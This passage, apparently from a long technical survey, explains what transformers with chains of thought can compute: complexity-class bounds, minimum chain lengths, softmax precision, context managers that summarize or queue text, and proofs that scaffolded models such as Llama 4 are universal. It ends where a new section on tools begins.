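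With polynomial chains, the upper and lower bounds match, and the model can solve exactly the problems in P. Since P is provably smaller than EXPTIME, no transformer of this kind can decide who wins chess on an n-by-n board with a chain of polynomial length. Nor can it solve NP-hard problems with such a chain, unless P equals NP. Even within P, for any fixed power of n, some problems need chains longer than that. This follows from the bound on CoT and the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that more problems can be solved with more time.

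At logarithmic precision, no one has proven that the chain adds power, because TC0 might equal P. The gain is proven, without relying on any conjecture, when the network stores each number in a constant number of bits. In a single pass, such a network can compute only what AC0 circuits can, and those provably cannot compute parity. Li and colleagues showed that with a linear chain it can compute parity and recognize every other regular language, provided that its vectors grow in proportion to log n.

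### One gate per token

Li and colleagues obtained their result by simulating circuits instead of Turing machines. They proved that T intermediate tokens are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates. Each token is the output of one gate, and the position codes that the network adds to its input vectors contain the description of the circuit.

For example, suppose a circuit computes "x₂ and not x₁" on the input 0, 1. The code at position 2 specifies a NOT gate whose input is token 1. The network retrieves token 1, which is 0, and writes 1 as token 3. The code at position 3 specifies an AND gate whose inputs are tokens 2 and 3. Both are 1, so the network writes 1 as token 4, which is the answer. This method works equally well for deep circuits because each gate gets its own forward pass.

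With polynomially many tokens, a model can compute anything that circuits of polynomial size can. This class, called P/poly, is larger than P because the theorem allows a different set of position codes, and so a different model, for every input length. It even includes problems that no program can solve. If all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, one such problem is to answer, for every input of length n, whether program n eventually stops. For each n the answer is a single bit, so a trivial circuit can output it, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can compute these bits for all n.

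P/poly is more powerful than P because it allows answers to be stored in the model in advance. Merrill and Sabharwal rule this out by using the same weights for every input length, and their polynomial-length chains therefore give P. A real model also has one set of weights, so P describes it better than P/poly does.

### How many steps a task needs

The model has to generate every intermediate token, so the minimum chain length matters. The Turing machine simulation gives only an upper bound on this length, and often a loose one. For example, a Turing machine needs n steps to check whether n bits are all 1, while a transformer can do this in one pass.

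Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved that if every attention head retrieves a single position, computing the parity of n bits needs a chain of thought whose length grows in proportion to n. This bound does not follow immediately from the assumption, because every bit of the input can influence which position a head selects.

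The proof starts by fixing a small share of the input bits, chosen so that the attention heads attend to them. Each vector in the network then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with n, so a chain of m tokens depends on at most a constant multiple of m bits. If m grows more slowly than n, fixing those bits too determines every token in the chain and the final answer, while leaving most of the input free. Flipping any free bit changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer must be wrong for some inputs.

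The same method shows that every regular language either needs no chain or needs one at least proportional to n. The languages that need none are those in AC0. The cups task is not in AC0, so for networks of this type, writing one order per swap is optimal up to a constant factor. In experiments on parity with up to 500 bits, Amiri and colleagues found that trained transformers still succeeded when the chain recorded only about every third intermediate result, but not when the gaps were larger.

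For other tasks, Amiri and colleagues found these minimum lengths:

| Task | Shortest possible chain | Chain known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Median of n numbers | proportional to n | proportional to n |
| Product of two n-digit binary numbers | proportional to n | proportional to n·log n |
| Route between two of V points in a network with E one-way roads | proportional to E·log V | proportional to E·log V |

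The content of the tokens matters too. If the chain for parity consists only of dots, its length has to grow faster than any polynomial in n. The kind of filler that helped GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics cannot replace the intermediate results in parity.

These bounds do not necessarily hold for the attention used in real transformers. Parity is in TC0, and some networks with softmax attention can in principle compute it in one pass. In practice, transformers trained without a chain struggle with parity on long inputs. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another type of attention would allow much shorter chains that transformers can also learn.

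In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) instead assume that little information can move through the network while it produces one token. Wherever the text is split in two, only a fixed-size summary and a fixed number of tokens retrieved by attention can pass from the earlier part to the later part. Under this limit, they proved that the chain must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for three tasks: deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, finding two numbers in a list that combine with the last one to make a multiple of m, and finding a route through a graph.

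Some tasks that need a chain need a shorter one. Suppose each entry in a list gives the position of another entry, and the task is to follow these pointers k times from the first entry. Tomlinson and colleagues show that k tokens are enough, however long the list is.

Their assumption is debatable, because comparing the numbers of 1s and 0s takes only a single majority gate. An idealized attention head could average all the bits and check whether the result exceeds one half. Still, with reasoning switched off, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on all three tasks fell to chance as inputs grew to about 100 items. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens grew roughly linearly with input length. Astra, a later model, solves far more without written steps, so the input length at which accuracy collapses has probably grown since.

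In the experiments, models also often wrote more than they needed. At 101 items, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens to compare 1s with 0s or to search for matching numbers. GPT-5.2, with its hidden reasoning off, needed only about 200 words of visible steps for nearly perfect accuracy on the matching and route tasks at that size. Limits of 50 and 100 words improved its accuracy, but not to that level. A model can therefore fail under a fixed limit at a task it could do with more room to write.

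### Running ordinary algorithms

Turing machines run most algorithms inefficiently. An ordinary computer can jump to any memory address in one step, while a Turing machine has to move its head there cell by cell. A Turing machine can take about t² steps to simulate t steps of an ordinary computer, so a chain of thought that imitates the Turing machine can need about t² tokens.

*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, June 2026) removes most of this overhead by simulating the computer directly. The chain of thought is a log of memory writes, and each entry contains an address and a value in binary. To read an address, the transformer attends to the latest entry for that address and retrieves its value. The log also records which line of the program comes next. For each instruction, the transformer looks up the current line, fetches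 the values it refers to, computes the result and writes a new entry bit by bit.

If addresses and values have w bits, simulating an instruction such as addition or comparison takes about w tokens. Multiplication and division require a series of smaller operations, which take about w² tokens in total. The overhead is small because w only has to be proportional to the logarithm of the input length plus the running time. For example, sorting a million numbers takes a computer about 20 million instructions, with addresses of about 25 bits. Ignoring constant factors, simulating this directly takes about 500 million tokens, while simulating it through a Turing machine takes about 400 trillion. Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths can be simulated directly in the same way. With a fixed vocabulary, the direct method cannot use far fewer tokens, because writing down a w-bit number takes a number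 of tokens proportional to w.

It is an open question whether an ordinary fixed-size transformer can run these algorithms as efficiently, because this result relies on changes to the transformer. One version needs vectors that grow with the square of log(n + t). Two others keep the network at a fixed size but pass extra information from one step to the next. One of these sends a vector along with each token, much like the latent-reasoning designs that raise opaque serial depth, and the other adds a recurrent layer, which updates a hidden state at every token.

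### Softmax attention and rounding

Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation depends on hard attention and on numbers whose precision grows with log(n + t(n)). It also prevents a position from attending to itself and slightly changes how the network normalizes its vectors. Hard attention and growing precision are the more serious departures from real models, which use softmax attention and usually round numbers to 16 bits or fewer.

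The vectors that compare positions cause the problem. When the network searches for position 1,000, the correct match scores 1, and position 999 scores only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ less. Numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart in 32-bit arithmetic, so rounding makes the two scores equal. Even with exact arithmetic, softmax attention would split its weight almost evenly between the two positions. To concentrate the weight on the right one, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 2 × 10¹³, and by much more for longer texts.

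Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, avoid this by designing a network whose vectors contain only −1, 0 and 1. They encode positions in binary. Any two positions differ in at least one bit, so the gap between their scores hardly shrinks as the text grows. If the best score exceeds all others by at least β, the softmax weights over n positions differ from the hard attention weights by at most 2n·e^(−β) in total. This total stays below 1/4 for a million positions when β is 16, and for a billion when β is 23. A small feed-forward network then resets any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to exactly that number, so errors do not build up from layer to layer.

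The construction requires a network whose depth and width grow with the logarithm of the running time. The network finds the latest write to a cell by binary search, which takes one layer per bit of the position. It also writes out the head's location in binary at regular intervals and adds the moves since the last record one layer at a time. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

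Two other constructions keep the network at a fixed size. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax attention is enough for any computation if the network also encodes the distances between positions. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, however, the chain in this proof is exponentially longer than the computation it simulates. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses constant precision but keeps hard attention. Each head attends a fixed distance back, and simulating one machine step takes about s^c tokens, where s is the number of tape cells the machine uses. A larger network makes c smaller. For a machine with two tapes, for example, c is 0.002 if the number of layers times the number of heads per layer is 6,000.

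The table, which draws mainly on Brösamle and Eckstein's comparison, gives the cost of simulating t steps of a Turing machine, ignoring constant factors.

| Construction | Attention | Bits per number | Network | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | log t | fixed size | t |
| Li and colleagues, one gate per token | softmax | constant | width log t, parameters t·(log t)² | t·log t |
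| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | t | fixed size | exponential in t |
| Li and Wang | hard | constant | fixed size | t·s^c |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | log log t | depth and width log t | t |

The upper limits still hold with softmax attention. A single pass with softmax attention and logarithmic precision is in TC0, so chains of logarithmic length stay in TC0 and chains of polynomial length stay in P. Simulating a Turing machine with about one token per step also remains possible if the network may grow slowly with the length of the computation. This growth does not reintroduce the P/poly problem, because a simple procedure builds the network for each length. Brösamle and Eckstein wrote a program that turns Turing machines into working transformers and tested the results on random machines.

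None of these constructions provides a single softmax network of fixed size that solves every problem in P with chains of polynomial length. Brösamle and Eckstein leave open whether the logarithmic growth is necessary. It may matter little for real models, since logarithms grow slowly, but it suggests where to look for the cause when a model fails on long chains. In Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku experiment, adding layers helped while adding precision did not.

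## Rewriting the context

In most of the constructions so far, the model can read its entire chain of thought at every step. A deployed model has a fixed window, so once the text outgrows it, the context manager has to remove some of the text. How much the model and scaffold can compute together depends on what the manager keeps.

### A fixed model with a context manager

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe a deployed language model as a system of three parts, (T, D, C). T is the trained transformer, which turns the N tokens in its window into a probability for every possible next token. D is the decoding rule, which picks one token, for example the likeliest. C is the context manager. It stores a text r, which starts out as the input and may be much longer than the window. Each step of the system has three stages:

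1. The context manager selects the tokens for the window: w = C_w(r).
2. The model and the decoding rule produce the next token: x = D(T(w)).
3. The context manager updates the stored text: r becomes C_r(x, r).

The system repeats these stages until it meets a stopping condition. T, D and C are the same for every input, and only the stored text can grow.

This definition puts no limit on C, and a context manager that can run arbitrary programs makes the system Turing-complete whatever the model does. Cui and colleagues therefore consider only simple managers. Such a manager can store a queue of tokens and a fixed amount of other information. It can take a fixed number of tokens from the front of the queue and add new ones at the back.

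### Whether a growing window still means one model

Many papers claim that transformers are Turing-complete, but Cui and colleagues argue that most of the proofs do not establish this. Turing-completeness requires that, for every computable function, a single fixed system computes it on inputs of every length. The usual proofs let the context window grow with the input and the chain of thought, let the numerical precision grow, or do both, so a longer input needs a different model. Cui and colleagues call this the scaling-family setting, in contrast to the fixed-system setting of (T, D, C).

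They compare it to circuits. If a Turing machine solves a problem in time T(n), a family of circuits of size about T(n)² solves it too, but no single circuit in the family is universal.

Cui and colleagues place 14 papers in the scaling-family setting, including those by Merrill and Sabharwal, Li and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues. All 14 let the window grow, and only two keep the precision constant. Not all of them overstate their results. Li and colleagues, for example, claim only that one can construct a transformer that simulates a Turing machine on a given input.

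Cui and colleagues accept the older results as statements about resources. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, for instance, gives a number of tokens and bits that is enough for t steps of computation. The comparison with circuits fits Li and colleagues' result better than Merrill and Sabharwal's. Li and colleagues need different position codes for every input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal keep the same weights and let only the window and the number of bits grow. Similarly, people call a laptop's programming languages Turing-complete even though its memory is fixed, because the same program could use more memory if it were available.

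*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) is another example. It constructs a single transformer of constant size that can compute any computable function described in its prompt. The paper acknowledges that practical models have bounded context windows and calls this a limitation of such proofs.

So the disagreement is partly about what "Turing-complete" should cover. But users cannot lengthen a deployed model's context window, so the fixed-system setting is the relevant one for them.

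### Repeated summaries give constant memory

Many scaffolds summarize old text when the window fills up. In the version that Cui and colleagues analyze, the model reads all the stored text while that text has fewer than N − 1 tokens, and the manager appends each new token. Once the text is longer, the manager gives the model the first N − 1 tokens with an instruction to summarize them, then replaces those tokens with the summary. For simplicity the summary is a single token, but the result also holds for longer summaries of up to half the window.

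This is enough for the cups task. With a window of eight tokens, the model first reads seven swaps and writes the resulting order of the cups as its summary. For each later summary, it reads the latest order and six more swaps. A list of a million swaps takes about 170,000 summaries.

Cui and colleagues prove that such a system has only constant memory. A Turing machine can simulate it by keeping a copy of the window on its tape, along with enough space to calculate one step of the model. The machine reads new input tokens into the copy when there is room. Because each summary goes to the front of the stored text, everything the model has written is always inside the window, and the text outside the window is input the machine has not read yet. The machine therefore reads its input once, from left to right, and the amount of tape it needs depends on the model but not on the length of the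 input. This means the system can recognize only regular languages.

The language of pairs of equal strings is not regular. Suppose the window can have M different contents. If there are more than M possible first strings, then two different ones, u and v, must leave the same content in the window. If the second string is u, the system gives the same answer whether the first was u or v, and one of those answers is wrong. The same argument shows that the system cannot recognize palindromes of every length. Cui and colleagues also include checking binary sums among the tasks it cannot do.

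With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 256,000 tokens, M is about 10^1,280,000. The length of the summary is a more practical limit. A 1,000-token summary from that vocabulary can hold at most about 16,600 bits, so it cannot preserve a random string of 20,000 bits.

### A queue gives memory proportional to the input

An appending manager also uses a fixed window, but it keeps the text outside the window. It gives the model the first N tokens of the stored text, adds the model's next token to the end and deletes the first token. The stored text works as a queue, and the model can go through it any number of times.

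The queue never becomes longer than the input, so a Turing machine can imitate the system with memory proportional to n. Cui and colleagues also prove that such a system, with a window of only two tokens, can do everything a Turing machine can do with that much memory. Schuurmans and colleagues proved in 2024 that any machine with linear memory can be turned into a rule that reads the first two tokens of a queue and appends at most one. Cui and colleagues show that a transformer with one layer and two attention heads can carry out any such rule.

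When the two tokens differ, one head gives about 73% of its weight to the first and 27% to the second, and the other head does the opposite. The feed-forward network can recover both tokens from these mixtures by solving two linear equations. It then looks up the result in a table with one entry for each pair of tokens. This construction uses ordinary softmax attention and constant precision.

Comparing two strings takes only linear memory, so a system with a queue can do it at any length even though the window holds just two tokens. (If the model could append two tokens per step instead of one, the queue could grow and the system would be Turing-complete.)

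### Letting the window grow with the memory a task needs

The window can also serve as the queue. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) considers a transformer that reads only its last s tokens. Whenever it writes a token, the oldest one drops out of the window. Each token combines a symbol with the state of the simulated machine. The next token depends on the state in the newest token and the symbol in the oldest. The position codes give the oldest token the highest attention score, and the feed-forward network applies the machine's rules.

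For example, a model can compare the strings `01` and `01`, with `/` as the divider and `;` as the end marker. The window starts as `01/01;` and the model copies it token by token. On the first pass, it crosses out the first character of the first string, keeps that character in its state, and checks it against the first remaining character of the second string, which it crosses out if the two match. The window now reads `x1/x1;`. After another pass it reads `xx/xx;`, so the strings are identical. Comparing two 1,000-character strings this way takes about two million tokens, but the window never has to hold more than about 2,000.

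Li and Wang proved that with a window proportional to s(n), where s(n) is at least n, a transformer of this kind solves exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n). The weights and precision do not depend on input length, and only the position codes change, following an explicit formula that marks the oldest token in the window. Cui and colleagues still count this as a scaling family because the window grows.

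The main drawback is that the model may have to write about t·s tokens to simulate t steps of a machine with s cells, because it has to copy the queue again and again. Li and Wang reduced this number in their later paper by splitting the memory into several queues of increasing size. Most steps involve only the smallest queue, and the model moves data to and from the larger ones less often.

### Deleting finished work

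*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) keeps both the window and the number of tokens small. In its chain of thought, the model writes one special marker when it starts a subtask, a second before the result and a third after the result. When the third marker appears, a simple program deletes the markers and the intermediate work, leaving only the result. Subtasks can be nested, much like function calls in a computer program.

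Suppose the model must decide whether "for every x there is a y such that x and y differ" is true when x and y can each be 0 or 1. It starts a subtask for x = 0, and within that another for y = 0, which returns "false". The subtask for y = 1 returns "true", so the one for x = 0 also returns "true". The program then deletes everything from that subtask except the result, and the model goes on to x = 1. With n variables, there can be 2ⁿ combinations to try, but the text only has to contain the model's current branch and a few results. For the ten-variable formulas that Yang and colleagues tested, deleting finished work reduced the longest text from 151,661 tokens to 649.

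To simulate an arbitrary Turing machine, Yang and colleagues let the model replace its entire text with a summary from time to time. The summary contains the machine's state, the position of its head and the used part of its tape, which is all that the rest of the computation depends on.

How often the model writes a summary matters. Suppose a machine runs for a million steps and its summary always takes 1,000 tokens.

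| When the model summarizes | Tokens written | Longest text |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | about 1 billion | about 2,000 |
| When the text is more than twice as long as its summary would be | about 2 million | about 3,000 |
| Never | about 1 million | about 1 million |

Yang and colleagues use the middle rule. It keeps the text short because a text that has not yet triggered a summary is at most twice as long as the summary would be. It also limits the total number of tokens written. Each summary is less than half as long as the text it replaces, which consists of the previous summary and the steps since then. Adding up these inequalities shows that the total length of the summaries is less than the length of the initial text plus the number of steps. A fixed transformer can therefore simulate T steps with memory S by writing a number of tokens proportional to T, in a window proportional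 to S.

A model that can rewrite its context can solve every problem in PSPACE with a window of polynomial size, while a model whose plain chain of thought has to fit into such a window can solve only problems in P.

The proof by Yang and colleagues uses hard attention, and its precision grows with the logarithm of S. Brösamle and Eckstein proved a similar result for low-precision softmax attention and called the method summarized chain of thought. The length of each segment is proportional to the memory the machine uses, and the total length of all segments is proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input. The network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the memory, whereas in their construction for a plain chain of thought they grow with the logarithm of the running time. For a machine that uses 10,000 memory cells and runs for a trillion steps, these base-2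 logarithms are about 13 and 40.

### Why the results agree

Cui and colleagues prove that a system that summarizes its context can recognize only regular languages, and Yang and colleagues prove that such a system can solve every problem in PSPACE. The two results are compatible because the system has about as much memory as its window can hold, and the papers make different assumptions about the window. Cui and colleagues fix its size for all inputs, so the memory is constant, while Yang and colleagues let it grow with the memory the task requires.

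| System | What grows with the input | What it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, fixed window | nothing except the unread input | regular languages at most |
| Queue outside a fixed window | the queue, to n tokens | everything in linear memory |
| Plain chain of thought | the window, with every step | P, if the window is polynomial |
| Summaries or a queue in a growing window | the window, to about S(n) tokens | everything in memory S(n), for S(n) of at least n |

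A model that summarizes its context can therefore do the two-strings task as long as the strings fit in the window, but with a fixed window it must fail once the strings exceed some length.

For a real model, the window limits memory but not the number of steps. A window of 256,000 tokens can hold about four million bits, and many long computations need much less. Li and Wang point to a 2025 theorem by Williams, which shows that any Turing machine that runs for t steps can be simulated with memory proportional to the square root of t·log t. Ignoring constant factors, a billion steps would need about 173,000 cells, fewer than the window's 256,000 tokens. But the simulation can take far longer than the original computation.

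### Small models trained to use short windows

These theorems concern expressivity, and several experiments test whether models can learn to work this way. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers with a window of 2,048 tokens to imitate a solving procedure, either with or without deleting finished work. One task was Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house and who owns the fish. With five houses, accuracy was 97% with deletion and 25% without it, which is close to guessing. With three houses, where the chain of thought is much shorter, both versions reached 99%. On satisfiability problems with ten variables, where the task is to decide whether a logical formula can be true, accuracy was 100% with deletion and 50% without it.

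The gap comes mainly from the limited context window, because the researchers cut off any chain that did not fit. When they removed the limit on some smaller problems, the plain chain could also reach near-perfect accuracy, but it took more computation to train.

Sudoku suits this approach because a hard puzzle takes more steps than an easy one but no more memory. Brösamle and Eckstein trained a 12-layer transformer to imitate a solver that searches through the possibilities. Each segment had 512 tokens plus the summaries. The training puzzles needed at most 4,096 tokens each, but the model also solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which needed between one and nine million tokens each. At nine million tokens, the model has to pass on a correct summary more than 17,000 times in a row.

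In both experiments, the researchers knew exactly what a summary had to contain and generated the training examples with a program. Open-ended reasoning has no such specification, so the model has to learn what to keep.

### Reasoning in segments with carried-over notes

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve competition mathematics in segments of 8,000 tokens. At the end of a segment, the scaffold keeps only the question, the first hundred tokens of the model's reasoning and the last 4,000 tokens. The model gets no instruction to write a summary. Its training, by reinforcement learning, rewards correct answers, so the model can learn to put what it will need later near the end of each segment.

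With up to five segments, the model can write 24,000 tokens of reasoning. It was at least as accurate as the same model trained to write 24,000 tokens in one continuous chain. When both versions were allowed to reason for longer than in training, the continuous one stopped improving at about 24,000 tokens, while the segmented one kept improving up to 128,000.

Short segments also reduce computation. In a continuous chain, each new token attends to all earlier ones, so a chain ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much attention computation. With segments of a fixed size, it takes only ten times as much. When the model writes about 94,000 tokens per problem during training, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months on one H100 AI chip with segments and 27 months with a continuous chain. At 24,000 tokens, segments reduced the time per training step only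 from 249 seconds to 215.

Larger models could do this to some extent without training. With segments of 16,000 tokens, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B-A3B scored about as well as they did with a continuous chain, but with segments of 8,000 tokens they did worse. Aghajohari and colleagues looked for a task that would make the method fail and chose crosswords, because the solver has to remember every word it has filled in. The models did about as well as with a continuous chain on 7 by 7 grids, but worse on 14 by 14 grids. This is consistent with the larger grids requiring more information than the carried-over text can reliably hold.

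Another method has the model write an explicit summary at the end of each segment, then start the next segment with only the question and that summary. *InftyThink* (2025) taught models to do this by imitation, using long chains of thought that researchers had split into pieces and another model had summarized. In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added reinforcement learning so that the model could also learn when to summarize and what to include. They tested the method on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition.

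| Model and method | Before reinforcement learning | After | Seconds per problem, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, continuous chain | 26.7% | 38.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 billion weights, summaries | 29.5% | 50.9% | 103 |
| 4 billion weights, continuous chain | 44.1% | 50.3% | 571 |
| 4 billion weights, summaries | 43.7% | 52.3% | 319 |

For the smaller model, summaries raised the final score by 12 percentage points. This may be partly because the model wrote more, about 23,000 tokens per problem instead of 18,000. For the larger model, the gain was only 2 points, less than one problem out of 30. Summaries reduced time more consistently, by a little over 40% for both models.

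To test whether the smaller model had learned to write better summaries, Yan and colleagues also replaced its summaries with ones by a separate model. Before reinforcement learning, this raised the score on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4%, and afterwards it lowered the score from 50.9% to 48.4%. The effects were small but went in the same directions on two other sets of competition problems. After training, the model apparently writes summaries that suit the way it continues from them. Making it summarize after a fixed number of tokens, instead of letting it choose when, lowered the score by another 2.5 points.

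### Compaction in coding agents

Coding agents, which write and test software over many steps, often run longer than their context window allows. Cui and colleagues note that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all have a command that replaces part of the earlier conversation with a shorter summary. Developers call this compaction, and it is a summarizing manager in the sense of (T, D, C).

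Cursor, which makes a coding tool, warns that compaction can make a model lose critical information. It trains its own model, Composer, to write the summaries during reinforcement learning, in the same scaffold that users work with. According to a summary of Cursor's results on daily.dev, this halved the errors due to compaction compared with an elaborate summarizing prompt, and the summaries used a fifth of the tokens. In one test, an early version of Composer 2 compiled the video game Doom for an unusual type of processor in 170 turns, repeatedly cutting more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. These are the company's own figures, and the Doom task is a single example, but it shows that a summary of about 1,000 tokens can be enough for a long programming task.

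The limit on summaries does not apply directly to an agent like this, because the agent's code and test results are stored in files. A 1,000-token summary cannot contain a 100,000-line program, but it can list the relevant files and the remaining work. Similarly, in the two-strings task, if the scaffold lets the model look up any character by its position, the model only has to remember its current position, which takes about 20 bits for strings of a million characters. If the model can also write to files, the window no longer limits its memory.

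## Why universality is easy to reach

Since 2023, researchers have proved that several existing language models can carry out any computation, without changes to their weights, if a simple scaffold feeds them text in the right way. These proofs concern particular trained models, whereas most of the theorems in earlier sections show only that suitable weights exist. But a small lookup table passes the same tests, so the proofs reveal little about how capable a model is.

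The researchers rely on a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. A system that can imitate one universal machine is therefore Turing-complete. They chose U(15,2), which Neary and Woods published in 2009. It has 15 states and two tape symbols, so its rules fit in a table of 30 entries. In state A, for example, the machine leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, then switches to state B if the symbol was 0 or stays in A if it was 1.

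### An external memory and 29 prompts

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to an external store of named values. The store holds a prompt for each of the 15 states, the symbol in each tape cell and the number of the current cell. The scaffold repeats three steps:

1. It fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol from the current cell.
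2. It sends the prompt to the model.
3. It searches the reply for commands in a fixed format and carries them out. They write a symbol, add 1 to the cell number or subtract 1 from it, and choose the next prompt.

The prompt for state A contains the commands for the symbol 0, followed by a line that replaces them with other commands if the symbol is 1. Worked examples of the same kind come first. The model only has to return the right one of two replies already in its prompt.

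State F does the same thing for both symbols, so there are only 29 cases. Schuurmans ran each of them with random choice switched off, and the model replied correctly every time. No other case can arise, so the system imitates U(15,2) for any number of steps.

Even this was difficult for models at the time. Some of the other models Schuurmans tried failed, and he could not get Flan-U-PaLM to handle conditions with an "else" branch reliably. The scaffold stores the tape, keeps track of the position and switches between prompts. Schuurmans restricted the scaffold's text processing to operations that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, so that it would not be universal on its own.

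### Lag systems

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removed the store and the command parser. Its scaffold keeps a single string of symbols, which works like the two-token queue in the previous section. The model gets a fixed set of instructions and can append two symbols in a step, while the scaffold still deletes only the first symbol in the string, so the string can grow. This system meets the fixed-system standard of Cui and colleagues because only the stored text grows with the input.

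Theorists call a set of rules that works this way a Lag system. Each rule specifies what to append when a certain pair of symbols is at the front. For example, three kinds of rule are enough to move a marker one place to the left:

- If the second symbol has the marker, append the first symbol with a marker.
- If the first symbol has the marker, append it without one.
- If neither has it, append the first symbol unchanged.

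| String | First two symbols | Symbol appended |
|---|---|---|
| a b c* d | a b | a |
| b c* d a | b c* | b* |
| c* d a b* | c* d | c |
| d a b* c | | |

If we read the string as a ring, the letters are still in the same order, and the marker has moved from c to b.

Moving the marker to the right is much harder, because a rule depends on the symbol it replaces and the neighbor on its right, but not the one on its left. The construction sends signals leftward around the whole ring until one reaches the cell to the right of the starting point. It needs several kinds of marker to record where the move began and detect when it is complete.

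When the string has n symbols, simulating a left move of a Turing machine takes 2n steps, and simulating a right move takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps, or slightly more if the string has to grow. For n = 1,000, that is 2,000 steps for a left move and about a billion for a right move. At 100 model calls per second, one right move would take nearly four months.

Schuurmans and colleagues wrote a procedure that turns any Turing machine into a Lag system. It gave 2,027 rules when applied to U(15,2). *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses a smaller version with 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. All but 14 of these append a single symbol.

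### Checking every rule on Llama 4

Lewandowski and colleagues used this Lag system to prove that Llama 4, a Meta model with published weights, is universal. Their system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start of every call, contains all 1,857 rules, with each symbol written as two tokens. An automated search refined the prompt's wording, using the rules the model got wrong to improve the next attempt. With the final prompt and random sampling turned off, Llama 4 applied every rule correctly.

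This finite check covers computations of any length. If the string is correct after some number of steps, its first two symbols match one of the tested rules, so it is also correct after the next step. Errors do not build up as long as the software returns exactly the same output whenever it gets the same input. Public weights let other people repeat the check. An earlier version of the proof used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since retired.

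The proof shows that Llama 4 can find a pair of symbols in a list and copy the matching output correctly in all 1,857 cases. This takes some reliability, but the researchers supplied the rules and the scaffold holds the memory.

Schuurmans and colleagues describe their model as unaided because they count the moving window as part of how a model generates text. But deployed models usually continue from the newest tokens, while their window shows the model the oldest ones. Under the definitions used here, the program that moves the window and stores the string is a scaffold.

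### Random networks

Schuurmans and colleagues ended their paper with a conjecture they called extreme, that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer already and that training only makes its inputs and outputs understandable to people. Lewandowski and colleagues tested this on small networks with fixed random weights. They trained only an encoder, which turns each symbol into a vector for the network to read, and a decoder, which turns the network's output back into a symbol.

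The code was trained for an attention network, a recurrent network and a network that adjusts part of itself as it reads, using 30 random initializations. Each run stopped when the network applied all 1,857 rules correctly, or after 20,000 rounds. With vectors of 64 numbers, every run succeeded, some in only about 1,000 rounds.

The researchers trained the code but not the network. They used the entire rule table in every training round and held back no rules for testing. This is legitimate because the proof requires every rule to work, but it leaves open how much of the table ended up in the code.

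A rough calculation suggests that the code may have room for all of it. The code has about 16,000 adjustable numbers, 64 for each of 249 symbols. A table of 1,857 arbitrary outputs would take about 15,000 bits. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, by Zhong and Andreas (2024), measured how much a random transformer can memorize when only the vectors for its input and output symbols are trainable. The random transformer stored 0.41 bits per trainable number, compared with 2.88 for a fully trained one. At 0.41 bits each, 16,000 numbers would hold about 6,500 bits. This is less than half of what an arbitrary table needs, but the real table may need fewer bits because a short procedure generates it from the 30 entries of U(15,2).

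The random network still contributes to the computation. The encoder gives a symbol the same vector regardless of its neighbor, but the rules depend on pairs of symbols, so the network has to combine the two vectors. Zhong and Andreas also found that such a network can contribute more than storage. They trained the symbol vectors of a random two-layer transformer on some of the sums of two numbers modulo 199 (the remainder after dividing by 199). With vectors of 1,024 numbers, the transformer got 100% of the sums left out of training right, and it could not have memorized those answers. Holding back some of the 1,857 rules in the same way would show whether the random networks there do more than help store the table.

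### A lookup table does as well

Schuurmans and colleagues also proved that a 4-gram model is universal with the same scaffold. An n-gram model predicts a token from the n − 1 tokens before it, using only a table of which tokens follow which. Here the table needs to list the one or two symbols to append after each pair of symbols that can come first. Each symbol can be stored as a number from 1 to 249, which fits in 8 bits, so the table's 1,857 rules take less than 6 kilobytes.

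This table does exactly what Llama 4 does in the proof, but faster and without a prompt. It can't answer a question in English, write a program or do anything else that makes Llama 4 useful. The proof therefore does not distinguish a large trained model from a 6-kilobyte table, so universality alone can't be evidence that a model is capable.

### One transformer, with and without tools

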